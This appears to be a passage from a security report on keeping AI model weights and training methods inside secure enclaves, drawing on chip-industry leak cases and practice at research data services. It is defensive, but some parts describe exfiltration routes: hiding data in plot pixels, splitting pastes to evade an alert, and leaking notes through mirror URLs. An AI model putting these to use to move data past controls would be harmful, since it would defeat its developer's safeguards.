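Starting in May 2024, another employee, Chen Wei-chieh, used an unsuspecting colleague's password to open files in the company's database and sent pictures of them to Chen Li-ming. The files covered a process one generation newer than the 2-nanometre one.

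The number of photographs is uncertain. TechNode (2025) reported more than 700 soon after the arrests. *台積電洩密案之營業秘密保護討論* (章, 2026), an article on trade-secret law, summarises other press reports that Chen took over 400 while working from home, before he left TSMC. *台积电泄密案新进展* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports more than ten documents and does not count photographs. These figures could all be true, since one document can fill many screens, but none is a court's count of the photographs.

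TSMC kept confidential how it discovered the leak, according to 章, but press reports cited in that article credit a monitoring system that flagged unusual access to the files. Investigators then checked a café's security footage, which showed Chen photographing a computer screen page by page. TSMC reported the case to the authorities on 8 July 2025, after an internal investigation, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026). That was almost two years after the meeting with Wu.

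In April 2026 a Taiwanese court sentenced Chen Li-ming to ten years in prison, Chen Wei-chieh to six, Wu to three and Ko to two. It also fined Tokyo Electron's subsidiary NT$150 million (about US$4.7 million), but may suspend the fine if the company pays the same total to TSMC and the treasury. Two of the men appealed, and the Supreme Court rejected their appeals on 30 July, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026).

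Remote work made some of these photographs possible, but banning it would not have prevented them all. Wu and Chen were at TSMC's headquarters when they took theirs. Wu also had legitimate access to the file, so a stricter login would have made no difference.

### Slides at home and customer accounts in an office

SK hynix, a South Korean maker of memory chips, had a similar problem with an employee at its Chinese subsidiary, identified in court reports only by his surname, Kim. In 2022 he received a job offer from HiSilicon, part of the Chinese company Huawei. He printed or photographed confidential documents from SK hynix's internal system and used some of them in his applications. Investigators counted more than 11,000 images, according to DIGITIMES, though these may include pictures of printed pages as well as screens.

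The indictment describes in detail one set of 77 photographs that Kim took of lecture slides with an iPad, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ex-SK Hynix Employee Took 77 Photos of HBM Technology on iPad*. He took them in his home office on about 20 May 2022, with the slides open on his company laptop. The slides covered hybrid bonding, a method of joining chips that manufacturers need for the fast memory in AI processors. The indictment doesn't say that he passed these pictures to a Chinese company.

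An internal audit at SK hynix caught him later that year. Prosecutors announced the charges on 7 May 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Former SK hynix Employee Sent to Trial for Leaking Technology*. The trial court sentenced him to 18 months in prison for leaking secrets about image sensors, the chips that turn light into digital pictures.

It acquitted him over the hybrid-bonding slides because the technology didn't fully meet the legal definition of "advanced technology". Asia Business Daily's *Former SK hynix Employee Sentenced to 1 Year and 6 Months* reported in August 2026 that the Seoul High Court had upheld the verdict and the sentence. Prosecutors could identify which file he had photographed, on which device and how many times, but they didn't get a conviction for it.

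In the third case, Coinbase, the largest US cryptocurrency exchange, had hired an outside company, TaskUs, to answer customers' questions. *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers* (Weiss, 2025) describes a civil complaint against TaskUs. One employee at its service centre in Indore, India, allegedly started stealing customer data in September 2024 and sometimes photographed as many as 200 accounts in a day.

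According to the complaint, criminals paid $200 a picture. They used the data to pose as Coinbase staff and trick customers into handing over cryptocurrency. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *TaskUs Employees Behind Coinbase Breach, US Court Filing Alleges*, the records included names, addresses, account balances and Social Security numbers. When TaskUs discovered the thefts, the employee's phone held data on more than 10,000 customers. At 200 accounts a day, collecting data on 10,000 customers would take about 50 working days.

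These claims come from one side of a lawsuit. The complaint describes a large conspiracy that included team leaders, but TaskUs calls the allegations meritless and says it found only two employees who stole customer data. TaskUs laid off 226 people who worked for Coinbase in Indore in January 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Coinbase told regulators that the breach affected more than 69,000 customers. It expected to spend between $180 million and $400 million on repairs and refunds, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Coinbase’s Customer Service Provider Sued Over Data Breach*.

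Weiss's account does not involve remote work. If the complaint is right, an employee took thousands of photographs while working for a company whose supervisors could have passed her desk and seen her. Working in an office limits photography only if the employer keeps phones out or has someone watch for them.

These people took slides, technical documents and customer records, not model weights. A person can read such material from a screen and use it straight away, so the cases are better evidence about the theft of algorithmic insights than about weights. They also show how a developer might discover the theft, because opening a file leaves a record even though photographing it doesn't. Such records reportedly raised the alarm at TSMC. In an enclave, every file opens on the developer's own servers, so the developer can collect the same records for all its researchers.

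### What each countermeasure can do

The table separates preventing a photograph from deterring the photographer and tracing the picture. The ratings are judgements based on how each measure works.

| Measure | Prevents the photograph | Deters people | Helps trace the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot blocking | No | Slightly | No |
| Visible watermark | No | Yes | If the picture turns up |
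| Hidden watermark | No | If people know about it | If the picture turns up and the code is readable |
| Record of opened files | No | If people know about it | Yes, by showing who opened what |
| Webcam software | Sometimes | Yes | Yes, by recording the moment |
| Privacy filter | Only from the side | No | No |
| Supervised room without phones | Usually | Yes | Yes, by showing who was inside |

### Marking the picture with the user's name

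A visible watermark covers the whole desktop with faint text or codes, so a photograph of the screen shows which session it came from. Citrix's version can show the user's login name, the laptop's network address and the connection time. Microsoft's shows a pattern of QR codes, each containing an identifier that an administrator can match to a session.

The server should add the watermark before it sends the picture. If the laptop adds it, the developer has to trust the laptop's connection program. A clipboard rule that only the laptop enforces has the same weakness.

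A watermark probably deters people most when it shows their own name. A researcher who wants to send a friend a quick picture of a funny result will notice her name across it. The deterrent effect is hard to measure, because nobody records the photographs they decide not to take. A watermark also makes small differences in colour on a plot harder to judge, and people who look at the watermark all day will ask for it to be fainter.

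To trace a leak from a watermark, the developer first needs the picture. They may get it if someone posts it online or sends it to a journalist, but a competitor who buys it has no reason to show it to anyone. In the TSMC case, the photographs went to an engineer who wanted to improve his employer's machines. The watermark would have been useful only after investigators had searched his devices, when they already had a suspect.

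The watermark may also name the wrong person. Chen Wei-chieh logged in with a colleague's password, so a watermark on his pictures would have named the colleague. The developer needs other evidence to show who sat at the screen, such as door records or a hardware key that belongs to one person. Without it, an investigator relying on the watermark could accuse an innocent researcher.

Hidden watermarks avoid covering the work with text. A program writes a code across the picture on the screen as changes in brightness too small for the user to notice. Another program reads the code from a photograph by finding the edges of the screen, straightening the image and measuring the changes.

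Reading a code from a photo of the screen is harder than reading it from a screenshot. The phone may be at an angle or slightly out of focus, and a lamp may reflect off the display. The screen's pixel grid can also interfere with the camera's and produce wavy bands. The code must also stay readable after the virtual desktop compresses its picture to send it to the screen.

Watermarks are hard to hide in a code editor because people notice even slight unevenness in its large areas of a single colour. Small changes blend into a detailed image, such as a photograph of a forest. A watermark recovery rate from tests on photographs may therefore be too optimistic for a code editor.

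Recovery rates need careful reading for another reason. Researchers often give the share of a code's bits that their program reads correctly, while an investigator usually needs the whole code. Suppose an enclave has 100 researchers and wants each watermark to identify the researcher and the minute within a year. That takes 7 bits for the person and 20 for the time. If the program reads each bit correctly 90 percent of the time, it gets all 27 right in only 6 percent of photographs:

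0.9^27 ≈ 0.06

Repeating the code makes it more reliable to read. If the watermark contains seven copies of each bit and the program takes the majority, the chance of misreading a bit falls from 10 percent to about 0.3 percent. The program would then recover the complete code from about 93 percent of photographs. This assumes that the errors are independent. A reflection that covers a quarter of the screen may damage several copies at once, so the copies should be far apart.

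Storing seven copies means the watermark has to carry 189 bits instead of 27, which makes it harder to hide. A developer could leave the time out of the watermark and identify only the researcher, then use the record of opened files to work out when she had that page on her screen.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include watermarking, secure printing and minimal paper copies in their document rules at level 3. At level 4 they add canary traps, which use deliberate misinformation to identify a leak. For example, a developer could change a different harmless detail in each team's description of a training method. If a competitor repeats one of the changed details, the developer knows which version leaked.

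A canary trap can work without the photograph, because the mark is in the information itself. But false details are risky in research, because somebody may copy an altered number into a real training run and spend a week looking for the mistake. The trap is safer in a planning document than in a notebook that people use to run code.

### Software that watches for phones

Some monitoring programs use the laptop's webcam to look for cameras. They take a picture every second or so and run an image-recognition model on it. If the program finds a phone pointing at the screen, it can blank the window and alert the security team. It may also look for a second face, which would have been relevant at Ko's home, where the photographer was a visitor.

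Blanking the screen when a phone appears can prevent a photograph if the program reacts within the second or two a person needs to take one. If the program waits for several pictures in a row to show a phone, it makes fewer mistakes but may react too late.

False alarms are the main practical problem. A program that checks one picture a second checks 28,800 in an eight-hour day. If it mistakes another object for a phone in one picture out of 10,000, each researcher has about three false alarms a day. A team of 50 has 144 a day, or almost 32,000 in a year of 220 working days. If one person in the team photographs a screen that year, the security staff have to find that alarm among all the others.

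Real phones cause unnecessary alarms too. The researcher in the earlier example approves her login on her phone, and she may pick it up to answer a call from her child's school. She will get used to her screen going black for no good reason, and security staff will get used to dismissing the alerts.

The webcam also films whatever is around the phone. In a researcher's home, that may include a letter on the desk or other people, such as her partner, who haven't agreed to be filmed. If the program recognises faces, it has to store data about them. The employer can reduce the intrusion by analysing the pictures on the laptop and immediately deleting any that don't trigger an alarm. The camera still points at her all day, though, and some people will refuse to work under it.

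A webcam covers only part of the room, so a day without alarms doesn't prove that nobody took a photograph. The program makes most sense for short sessions with very sensitive material, where the researcher has agreed to the monitoring and someone has time to check each alarm. It makes less sense as a requirement for ordinary daily work.

### Privacy filters and windows

A privacy filter is a plastic sheet that fits over the screen. Its tiny vertical slats, like those of a blind, make the screen look bright from the front and dark from the side. It protects against a stranger in the next seat on a train secretly reading or photographing the screen.

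A privacy filter doesn't stop the researcher from photographing her own screen, because her phone gets the same clear view that she needs to work. It would also have done little in the TSMC meetings, where the person at the laptop was helping the photographer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues place privacy screens or filters at level 4 and measures against surveillance through windows at level 3. If the screen faces a window, a camera across the street can see it, and turning the desk may cost less than any product.

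Privacy filters are cheap but slightly annoying, because they dim the screen and keep two people debugging side by side from both seeing it clearly. In a locked room where everybody is allowed to see the work, removing the filter reduces security very little.

### Rooms without phones

Keeping cameras out of the room is the only measure here that directly prevents the researcher from photographing her screen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues introduce this gradually:

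| | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones and other outside devices | No personal devices for AI research | None in secure research areas | None in secure research areas |
| Remote work on insights | Allowed, with controls | Only from approved fixed locations | Not allowed |
| Checks on people | Spot checks for compliance | Screening when they leave secure workspaces | The same, plus government-style vetting for some insights |

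The level 3 rule on personal devices wouldn't stop a researcher from photographing her screen, because she could still have her phone next to her keyboard. Only the level 4 ban keeps the phone outside.

Exit screening supports the ban by checking people for devices and papers as they leave. It can't find a picture that a phone has already sent, so the room should also block radio signals. Level 4 bans wireless internet in secure facilities and includes metal shielding that blocks these signals, although the shielding is mainly meant to stop equipment from leaking signals that an outsider could pick up.

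The ban on phones has to be combined with limits on remote work. A phone-free room doesn't help if Wu can carry his laptop out of it and open the same file in a meeting room with a visitor. The enclave should accept sessions for the most sensitive work only from terminals inside the secure rooms. With that rule, Ko couldn't have opened the file at home, and Kim couldn't have photographed the slides in his home office.

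The experts in this RAND study disagreed about physical security. Some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that advanced measures such as soundproofing and shielding were necessary or worth the cost, while most of those from intelligence agencies supported them. The three photography cases don't settle this disagreement, because they all involved people using phones or a tablet in front of the screen. They are a good reason to ban phones, but they aren't evidence of whether spies can pick up radio signals from a monitor.

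Statistical agencies have used rooms of this kind for years. In the UK, a SafePod is a small purpose-built room, usually at a university, with a desk, a screen, controlled entry and a security camera. A researcher books a session, leaves her phone outside and connects to data that stay in a remote data centre. She uses much the same technology as someone with a virtual desktop at home, but the operator controls the space around the screen.

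The US equivalents are the federal statistical research data centres, which the Census Bureau runs with universities and other partners. Approved researchers work at terminals in these secure rooms, which make copying difficult, and the data stay on the bureau's servers. Researchers also take an oath to keep the data confidential. Unlawful disclosure can bring up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000, which deters people who might still try to copy the data.

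These rooms are close to what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe at level 4. An AI developer could put a secure room in each city where it has researchers and connect all the rooms to one enclave, so that researchers could work from approved fixed locations without moving to the data centre. Level 5 adds travel restrictions and living quarters on the site. A SafePod is far less strict than that, since its users are free to go home after a session.

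A Taiwanese court used an even simpler version in a separate criminal case over TSMC's secrets. *刑事裁定 115年度刑營聲字第5號* (智慧財產及商業法院, 2026) lets the defendant and his lawyer read certain files only in the court's rooms and on its equipment, and bans photography, copying by hand and every other kind of reproduction. The court couldn't refuse access because the defence had to see the evidence, so it controlled where they read it.

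The ban on handwritten copies matters for short secrets. Someone who writes 20 words a minute can copy a 500-word page in 25 minutes. RAND's sealed room for weights allows notes on paper, which is reasonable because nobody can write out a terabyte by hand. A room that protects a training method needs a stricter rule, such as numbered notebooks that stay inside, though the researcher can still remember the main idea.

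Phone-free rooms create small problems that an administrator has to solve before the first day. The researcher can't approve her login on a phone, so she needs a hardware key that the developer issues and checks. Someone with a Bluetooth hearing aid or insulin pump needs an exception, and a parent needs a number that the school can call. If staff have to improvise these arrangements at the door, they will soon let phones back into the room.

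Daily use is the largest cost of a secure room. A developer with 50 researchers who debug checkpoints needs close to 50 seats and must staff the entrance whenever a training run might fail. Even statistical data centres, whose users come less often, have moved some access to researchers' homes. A developer could reserve the seats for its most sensitive training methods and let people do other work at ordinary desks, provided the virtual desktops there can't open the protected files.

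## How do code and results cross the boundary?

Files enter and leave an enclave mainly through its airlock, where someone reviews each request. Code can also come in more easily through a package mirror, which supplies published software, or through a code server inside the enclave. With an unrestricted clipboard, a researcher can bring in a short fix and take out one plot in about 20 seconds. If both have to go through an airlock, she spends about ten minutes on the requests and waits for two reviews, each of which may take anywhere from an hour to more than a week.

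### The airlock, step by step

Azure TRE is Microsoft's open-source design for a trusted research environment. Suppose the researcher in the earlier example wants to take out her plot of the layer that responded too strongly. Under the process in Microsoft's *Airlock*, she and the reviewer would go through these steps:

1. She creates a draft request. The system sets up a storage area for that request alone and gives her a link to it, and she uploads the plot from her virtual machine.
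2. She submits the request, and the system moves the plot to a second storage area. If the operator has turned on the automatic scan, a program checks the file for security problems and quarantines it if it finds any.
3. A reviewer, whom Microsoft calls the airlock manager, gets an email. He opens the plot on a machine inside the enclave and approves or rejects it.
4. If he approves it, the system moves the plot to storage outside the enclave and sends her a link, which she uses to download it to her laptop.

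The system logs every step, so an investigator can later find out who requested a file and who approved it. Moving the file when the researcher submits it should also prevent her from swapping it for another after the review.

The download link is a weaker point because it contains a token that works like a temporary password, and the storage accepts connections from the internet. Anyone who gets the link may be able to download the file. A weight enclave could keep approved files on the company's internal network and require a normal login.

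A file going in takes the same steps in the opposite direction. It starts in storage that the researcher can reach from her laptop, and the system moves it into the enclave only after the scan and the review. The scan matters more in this direction because the main danger is hostile code. Outgoing files depend more on the human review, since a virus scanner can't detect whether a plot reveals confidential information.

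Microsoft's user guide *Importing and exporting data with Airlock* tells researchers to copy the storage link and paste it into the virtual machine. That doesn't work if the clipboard is off in both directions, and the link contains a long random token that is impractical to type by hand. The operator therefore has to make the airlock's web page available inside the virtual desktop too. At King's College London, researchers start an export from a shortcut on the virtual desktop, according to the university's user guide.

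Microsoft's design initially assigns review to the workspace's owner, who may be the head of the project that wants the file. King's College London's *CREATE TRE Architecture Design* separates permission to import from permission to export, and requires training for people who approve exports. For unusual files in a weight enclave, a reviewer from outside the project would probably be better, since a project leader with a deadline has a reason to approve them.

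### Packages and shared code

Most of the code a researcher uses comes from other people. A notebook that plots a model's activations may need dozens of packages (published bundles of code), and a virtual machine without internet access can't download them. If she had to request each one through the airlock, the paperwork might take up her first week.

A package mirror is a server that fetches packages from public collections and passes them on to machines in the enclave. A researcher types her usual installation command, and her virtual machine contacts the mirror instead of the internet. Azure TRE includes mirrors for Python, the statistics language R and Linux system software.

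Hostile packages can also enter through the mirror, so an administrator may restrict it to an approved list or hold back new versions for a week while other people discover the bad ones. The mirror should also fetch only from fixed addresses. If a researcher could choose the address, she could write secret notes into a URL on a server she controls, and the mirror would send them there when it requested that URL.

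Every enclave has to do much the same work to maintain its approved list. At a workshop on user experience, participants suggested a shared repository of "trusted packages" for all trusted research environments, according to UK TRE's *TRE Satellite Event notes*.

Internal code hosting does a similar job for the team's own code. Azure TRE uses Gitea, a program for hosting Git projects, to keep copies of outside code where researchers can reach them. An AI company could copy the code on its ordinary server into the enclave every five minutes. A researcher could then write a fix on her laptop, send it to the ordinary server, and fetch it from the copy inside the enclave a few minutes later. The copying must run only into the enclave, so that it can't carry anything out.

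### What the reviewer looks for

In a trusted research environment, the reviewer mostly checks whether a result could identify someone, as a count of three patients in a small town might. Genomics England, which runs a research environment for genetic and health data, rejects requests if the form itself mentions a count between one and four, according to its guide *How to use the Airlock application to import and export files*.

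*Setting up output checking processes* (Green, Kendal and colleagues, 2024) recommends that two people check each set of results, one after the other, and that one person check code. The guide draws partly on a three-day retreat for people who run these checks, which had 21 delegates (Green and Ritchie, 2024, *Output checking retreat*).

Notebooks are a problem because they store intermediate results that nobody needs outside. Green and colleagues say it isn't clear how best to handle them, but provisionally recommend the practice of one data service, which treats a notebook as code, without its results, and lets researchers submit the results in a separate document. A weight enclave's airlock could automatically remove all stored results from notebooks, which would prevent the most likely accident, releasing results left in a notebook by mistake.

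Green and colleagues also advise data services to assume that researchers don't falsify results to extract data or hide information in their files. They say there is good evidence for this, and the assumption is sensible for a service whose main problem is honest mistakes. It isn't suitable for a weight enclave meant to stop a dishonest insider.

Each pixel in an image has three colour values, and changing the last bit of each makes no visible difference. A 1920 by 1080 image has about 6.2 million of these bits, enough to hide 778 kilobytes. The researcher could hide many pages of notes in her plot. Hiding the 42-megabyte adapter from the earlier comparison would take 54 plots, and a terabyte of weights would take almost 1.3 million.

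A reviewer looking at a picture cannot see data hidden in its fine detail. The airlock can destroy most of this data by saving the picture again in a format that discards fine detail, such as JPEG. Data hidden with more robust methods would survive, but those methods hold less, so the airlock should also count how much data each person takes out.

Size limits need more thought in a weight enclave than in a medical airlock. Genomics England tells users to split large exports into pieces of up to 4 gigabytes and reassemble them outside. That makes sense when a reviewer approves the contents. In a weight enclave, 250 such pieces would hold a terabyte, so the airlock should refuse 4-gigabyte files unless someone has specifically approved moving a model.

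Algorithmic insights are harder to check for than weights. To recognise that a plot reveals a new training method, the reviewer has to know the method, which works against compartmentalisation. A reviewer from the researcher's own team already knows the method but is less independent than one from the security team, who may not recognise what the plot reveals.

### How long reviews take

According to Genomics England's *How we process your application to import and export data*, a file review should take at most seven working days, not counting time spent waiting for the researcher's answers. It sometimes takes ten, so researchers are advised to apply ten full working days before they need the file. The airlock team decides simple requests itself and refers others to a committee of six, at least two of whom must approve.

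Green and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a faster service, in which staff clear 85 percent of requests in one day and another 10 percent in three days, while the remaining 5 percent need new thinking and take an indefinite time. They advise the service to promise an answer within three days, even if the answer is sometimes that staff need more time. They warn against promising a longer time just to be safe, because response times tend to lengthen towards the promised time.

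### One fix and one plot

Suppose the researcher has written a 30-line fix on her laptop. She wants to run it on the checkpoint in the enclave and show the resulting plot at a meeting. With an unrestricted clipboard, she copies the fix and pastes it into her notebook, then copies the plot and pastes it into her slides. At five seconds each, these four steps take about 20 seconds.

To transfer material through the airlock, a researcher saves it as a file, follows the steps in Microsoft's user guide and opens the file at the other end. There are about ten steps in total, including opening the right page, filling in the request, generating the links, uploading, submitting and downloading. At 30 seconds each, a transfer takes five minutes of the researcher's own time.

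| | Free copy-paste | Inward-only paste | Airlock for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 4 | 12 | 20 |
| Her own time | 20 seconds | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Reviews | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total if a review takes an hour | 20 seconds | 1 hour 5 minutes | 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Total if a review takes seven working days | 20 seconds | 7 working days | 14 working days |

The table leaves out the code's running time. The two waits add up because the plot doesn't exist until the fix has arrived and run. If the fix contains a mistake that she can correct only on her laptop, she has to start again with another request.

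She may retype the fix instead of waiting. At 40 characters a line, the 30-line fix is 1,200 characters long, which takes four minutes to type at 60 words a minute. The request alone would take her longer, even before the review starts. An airlock for short pieces of incoming code therefore mainly leads people to retype them. It also adds little protection, since the retyped code does the same thing as the file would.

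Inward-only paste removes this problem, and so does the copied code server, which takes three commands and about five minutes. With either one, the plot still has to go out through the airlock, where a review is more useful.

The plot may not need to leave the enclave if everyone at the meeting can open it there. The researcher might also share her screen in a video call, which Green and colleagues call controversial but enormously valuable. They recommend it within project teams, partly because it reduces how many files people ask to take out. Some data services ban screen sharing, and many have no clear policy. Genomics England's *Importing and exporting files using the Airlock* forbids sharing the screen with anyone who isn't an approved user.

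Green and colleagues think a data breach through screen sharing is not a realistic risk, because viewers see only a little of the data and can't search the rest. This argument applies well to weights but poorly to algorithmic insights. An AI developer could reasonably allow screen sharing for a plot of activations and ban it for a description of a new training method.

### What users complain about

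The most relevant survey comes from the UK's Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC). It asked users of trusted research environments how they get access to data, use software and retrieve their results. The survey took about ten minutes and was open from 8 July to 30 September 2024 (UKRI, *Trusted Research Environment User Experience Survey (ESRC)*, 2024).

*Trusted Research Environment Survey 2024* (Welpton, 2025), by the ESRC's head of data services infrastructure, summarises the answers. They fall into two groups that an AI developer should keep separate.

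The first group of complaints is about getting permission to start. Researchers described this as long and drawn out, and many believed it took more than 12 months. They often didn't understand the whole process or know how long each part should take. These complaints aren't about virtual desktops, because researchers wait for approval before they see one. They also don't apply to weight enclaves, because an employee who debugs her own company's models wouldn't normally have to wait a year.

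The second group concerns the work itself. Most researchers found it easy to move around the environment and find their data. They were increasingly frustrated by the lack of computing power, but an AI company's enclave is more likely to have enough. After access, they found imports and outputs the most unclear and bureaucratic part. This problem also applies to AI researchers, who would have to use the same kind of airlock.

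The survey can't show how common these complaints are. Welpton doesn't give the number of respondents, and the only percentage in the summary is the more than 80 percent who found training valuable. People chose whether to answer, so those with strong opinions may be overrepresented. Anyone who gave up during the approval process may also be missing. The survey is still better evidence than an operator's own impression. The ESRC has acted on similar concerns in *Future Data Services Phase 1* (2025), which concentrates on fixing "broken and outdated processes" that get in researchers' way.

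*Trusted Research Environment users* (2023) contains recommendations for operators, which the SATRE project condensed into a usability principle in the first version of its common specification for these environments. The principle, set out in SATRE's *Architectural Principles*, is that an environment should work for all users and minimise barriers, though security and usability often conflict. This is design advice, so it can't be used to estimate how many people dislike a blocked clipboard.

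Participants in the UK TRE workshop mentioned desktop problems such as unfamiliar tools, extra approvals, and the annoyance of setting up a machine exactly as one likes it and then having to change everything. The workshop notes are a list of ideas from a discussion, so we can't tell from them which problem matters most.

### Workarounds

Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies and concluded that each person weighs the effort of complying with security rules against the benefit. They called the amount of effort a person will tolerate the "compliance budget". Once an employee has used it up, she starts looking for ways around the rules, including rules she would have followed when less was demanded of her.

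If the researcher moves a fix and a plot across the boundary six times a day, the two airlocks take an hour of her work, not counting waits. She also has to deal with a VPN, a hardware key and a screen that lags slightly behind her typing, and she will only put so much effort into security. Adding one small rule may therefore lead people to break a different one.

Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014) drew on 118 interviews at a large multinational company to describe "shadow security", in which employees who cared about security but felt unable to follow the official rule made up their own safer-looking alternative. Security staff usually didn't know about these workarounds. The researchers recommended that companies learn from the workarounds instead of only trying to eliminate them.

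In a weight enclave, retyping the fix would be a harmless workaround. Photographing the plot and cropping out the file names would be riskier, although the researcher might feel she had been careful. An administrator who discovers that fifty people retype code every day has a good reason to set up a code server, and if people are photographing plots, the airlock is probably too slow.

Both studies relied on interviews, which work well for learning why people break rules but can't reliably measure how often they do. Neither study concerned virtual desktops for model weights, so they don't support predictions about how many researchers would take photographs.

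Genomics England relies partly on punishment. It treats screenshots and handwritten copies as serious breaches, and researchers who take notes by hand have to submit them through the airlock as text files. For a breach, it may ban the researcher's whole institution and take legal action, which probably deters people because their colleagues would suffer too. An AI company can dismiss an employee, but it has no equivalent to banning the whole institution. Harsh penalties may also lead people to hide small mistakes that the security team would want to know about.

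The usual reply to research on workarounds is that training and better tools reduce both the burden on researchers and the temptation to bypass the rules. Green and colleagues report that training researchers noticeably improves output checking and helps them to understand the rules, though not necessarily to like them. Respondents to the ESRC survey agreed that training helped them prepare results for release. Checkers have fewer questions about a well-prepared request and clear it sooner.

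But training can't shorten a queue or remove the ten steps. The survey also measured whether people valued the training, not whether they later took fewer screenshots. Better tools seem more likely to reduce the burden itself. SACRO, a program for checking statistical results, compares each result with the rules as the researcher produces it. It can accept the result, reject it or pass a request for an exception to a human checker. Green and colleagues expected it to replace one of the two checkers.

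DARE UK, a programme that supports trusted research environments, reports that working software was only part of the challenge, because users also need to know how to install SACRO, read its results and deal with anything unexpected.

### When results change every hour

Medical researchers can tolerate a slow airlock partly because they don't use it often. A table of hospital admissions is still correct a week later, and the researcher may spend months writing a paper around it. But a plot of a training run may be out of date within a couple of hours, so a seven-day review would make it useless for deciding what to do next.

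Delays in bringing code in can cost money too. Suppose a training run on 1,000 graphics processors has stopped, and each processor costs $2 an hour even when idle. A one-hour review of the fix would cost $2,000. A review that took seven working days, or nine days including a weekend, would cost $432,000. No developer would accept that, so somebody would quickly create an emergency route, and people would soon use it for things that weren't emergencies.

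The other difficulty is the number of requests. One of the activity notes for the output checkers' retreat describes an ideal researcher as someone who submits only routine results, "perfectly labelled and described, rarely". An AI team is far from this ideal. If 50 researchers each want to take out six plots a day, they make 300 requests. If two people each spend ten minutes on every request, the checking takes 100 hours a day, which is full-time work for about 13 people.

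Green and colleagues suggest sorting requests by difficulty, so that a computer or a junior checker handles the routine ones. If a program could release nine out of ten of the 300 daily plots, the remaining 30 would take ten hours of checking a day. A weight enclave could define a plot as routine if it is under 100 kilobytes, the airlock has re-saved it as a JPEG, and it is going to a company laptop. At that size, all 300 plots would add up to at most 30 megabytes a day, or 6.6 gigabytes in a year of 220 working days. That is 0.66 percent of a one-terabyte model, within the yearly total of 1 percent that RAND suggests.

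This works for the weights, but counting bytes doesn't show whether a plot reveals a training method. The developer would have to exclude the most sensitive projects from automatic release and accept some risk for the others.

Such automation isn't yet routine in trusted research environments. In 2025, DARE UK surveyed 63 UK organisations that together supported nearly 7,000 active projects a year, and it listed automating processes among the areas that need more work. It also found that these environments are starting to support the training of AI models, so their operators may soon face similar problems, including whether to let a trained model leave. Green and colleagues note that a model may contain information about individual people in its training data, and that specialists can't yet say what level of risk is acceptable for most models.

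AI companies have an advantage over hospitals and universities because their researchers mostly need to show results to colleagues, while medical researchers eventually have to take theirs out to publish them. An AI company can put a chat program, a document editor and meeting software inside the enclave. A researcher who can't paste a plot into the chat on her laptop could then share it inside the enclave without using the airlock. This brings more conversations and people into the enclave, so the company still has to restrict each project's channels to the people who work on it.

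## How often are the restrictions relaxed?

The rate is unknown. Organisations that run secure environments publish guides to their current rules, but these don't include how often staff grant exceptions or how long the exceptions last. The closest available figure comes from UK Biobank, a British charity that gives researchers access to health data on 500,000 volunteers. It moved its users onto a closed online platform in 2024, but by mid-2026 about 200 institutions held exemptions that let them download data, UK Biobank (2026) reported after an internal investigation.

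UK Biobank's *Guidance on Data Downloads and Exemptions* describes these exemptions as rare. About 1,500 institutions could download data before the change, and 200 is about 13 percent of that. The comparison is rough, because some of the 200 may have joined later and the figure excludes requests the charity refused.

A count of exceptions can also mislead, because some exceptions last much longer than others. Suppose 50 researchers each log in to a weight enclave once a day on 220 days a year, for a total of 11,000 sessions. If an administrator grants 20 exceptions that each open one person's clipboard for five working days, the clipboard is open in 100 sessions, or 0.9 percent. If the administrator instead gives two people permanent exemptions, it is open in 440 sessions, or 4 percent. A useful rate would therefore be the share of sessions with the clipboard open, but no operator discussed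 below publishes one.

### Two clipboards that let text in

The clearest sign of a loosened clipboard rule comes from SD Desktop, a virtual desktop for sensitive data run by CSC, the Finnish computing centre. According to a copy of CSC's *Working with your virtual desktop* archived in May 2024, users could copy and paste between programs inside the desktop, but pasting from their own computers was "entirely disabled".

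To bring in a short script, a user had to put an encrypted copy in CSC's storage service, open an import program on the virtual desktop and copy the file across. The user also had to type a password into the import program, because the password box didn't accept pasted text either.

By 2026, users could paste text into the desktop but still couldn't copy anything out, according to CSC's *Working with your Desktop*. They pressed three keys to open a clipboard panel, chose text input, and could then paste until the session ended.

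This looks like a permanent change, but the older text comes from a preview version of the guide, which may not have matched the live service. Neither version gives a date or a reason for the change.

CSC also runs stricter desktops for researchers who reuse official health records and similar data. According to the version of CSC's *Working with your Desktop* for these desktops, researchers can import only datasets they have permission to reuse, and CSC's helpdesk must carry out every export, whereas on an ordinary SD Desktop the project manager can export files. The clipboard rule is the same on both, so CSC apparently sees little danger in letting researchers paste text in, even on the stricter desktops.

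England's health service also lets users paste material in, and pastes over 1 kilobyte trigger the alert described earlier. NHS Digital, now part of NHS England, says staff may also ask for evidence of why someone needed a large paste. The paste apparently goes through before staff ask any questions.

The 30-line fix from the earlier example is 1,200 characters long, so pasting it whole would trigger the alert, but pasting it in two halves probably wouldn't. The alert is therefore better at catching someone who pastes in a large program all at once than someone who pastes it in small pieces.

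In February 2025 the service was planning a way to bring in larger amounts of code. It now has a separate route for reference data, meaning lists that help researchers classify or interpret patient records. NHS England's *Import reference data* sets the limit at 2 gigabytes per file, two million times the size of a paste that triggers an alert. Researchers must give information about the file when they upload it, so staff don't have to find out afterwards what it was.

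The rules for taking work out are much stricter. NHS England requires users to submit all outputs, including code, for checking before they can download or share them. A separate NHS system also required people to enable clipboard access before pasting anything in, although they could always copy and paste inside it, according to *Using Databricks in the Data Access Environment*.

### Twelve sets of rules

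The table compares twelve environments, run by ten operators, for health and other sensitive data. They were chosen because information about them was available, so the proportions don't represent the whole field. The table shows stated rules, and staff may allow more or less in practice. A dash means the rule is unknown.

| Environment | Paste in | Paste out | Upload | Download |
|---|---|---|---|---|
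| CSC, ordinary desktops | Text | No | Encrypted files | By the project manager |
| CSC, stricter desktops | Text | No | Approved datasets | By CSC's helpdesk |
| NHS England | Small amounts of code | — | Reference files up to 2 GB | After a check |
| *Using Databricks in the Data Access Environment* | Once enabled | — | — | — |
| Duke University | Yes | No | — | — |
| UVM | No | No | Through a transfer service | — |
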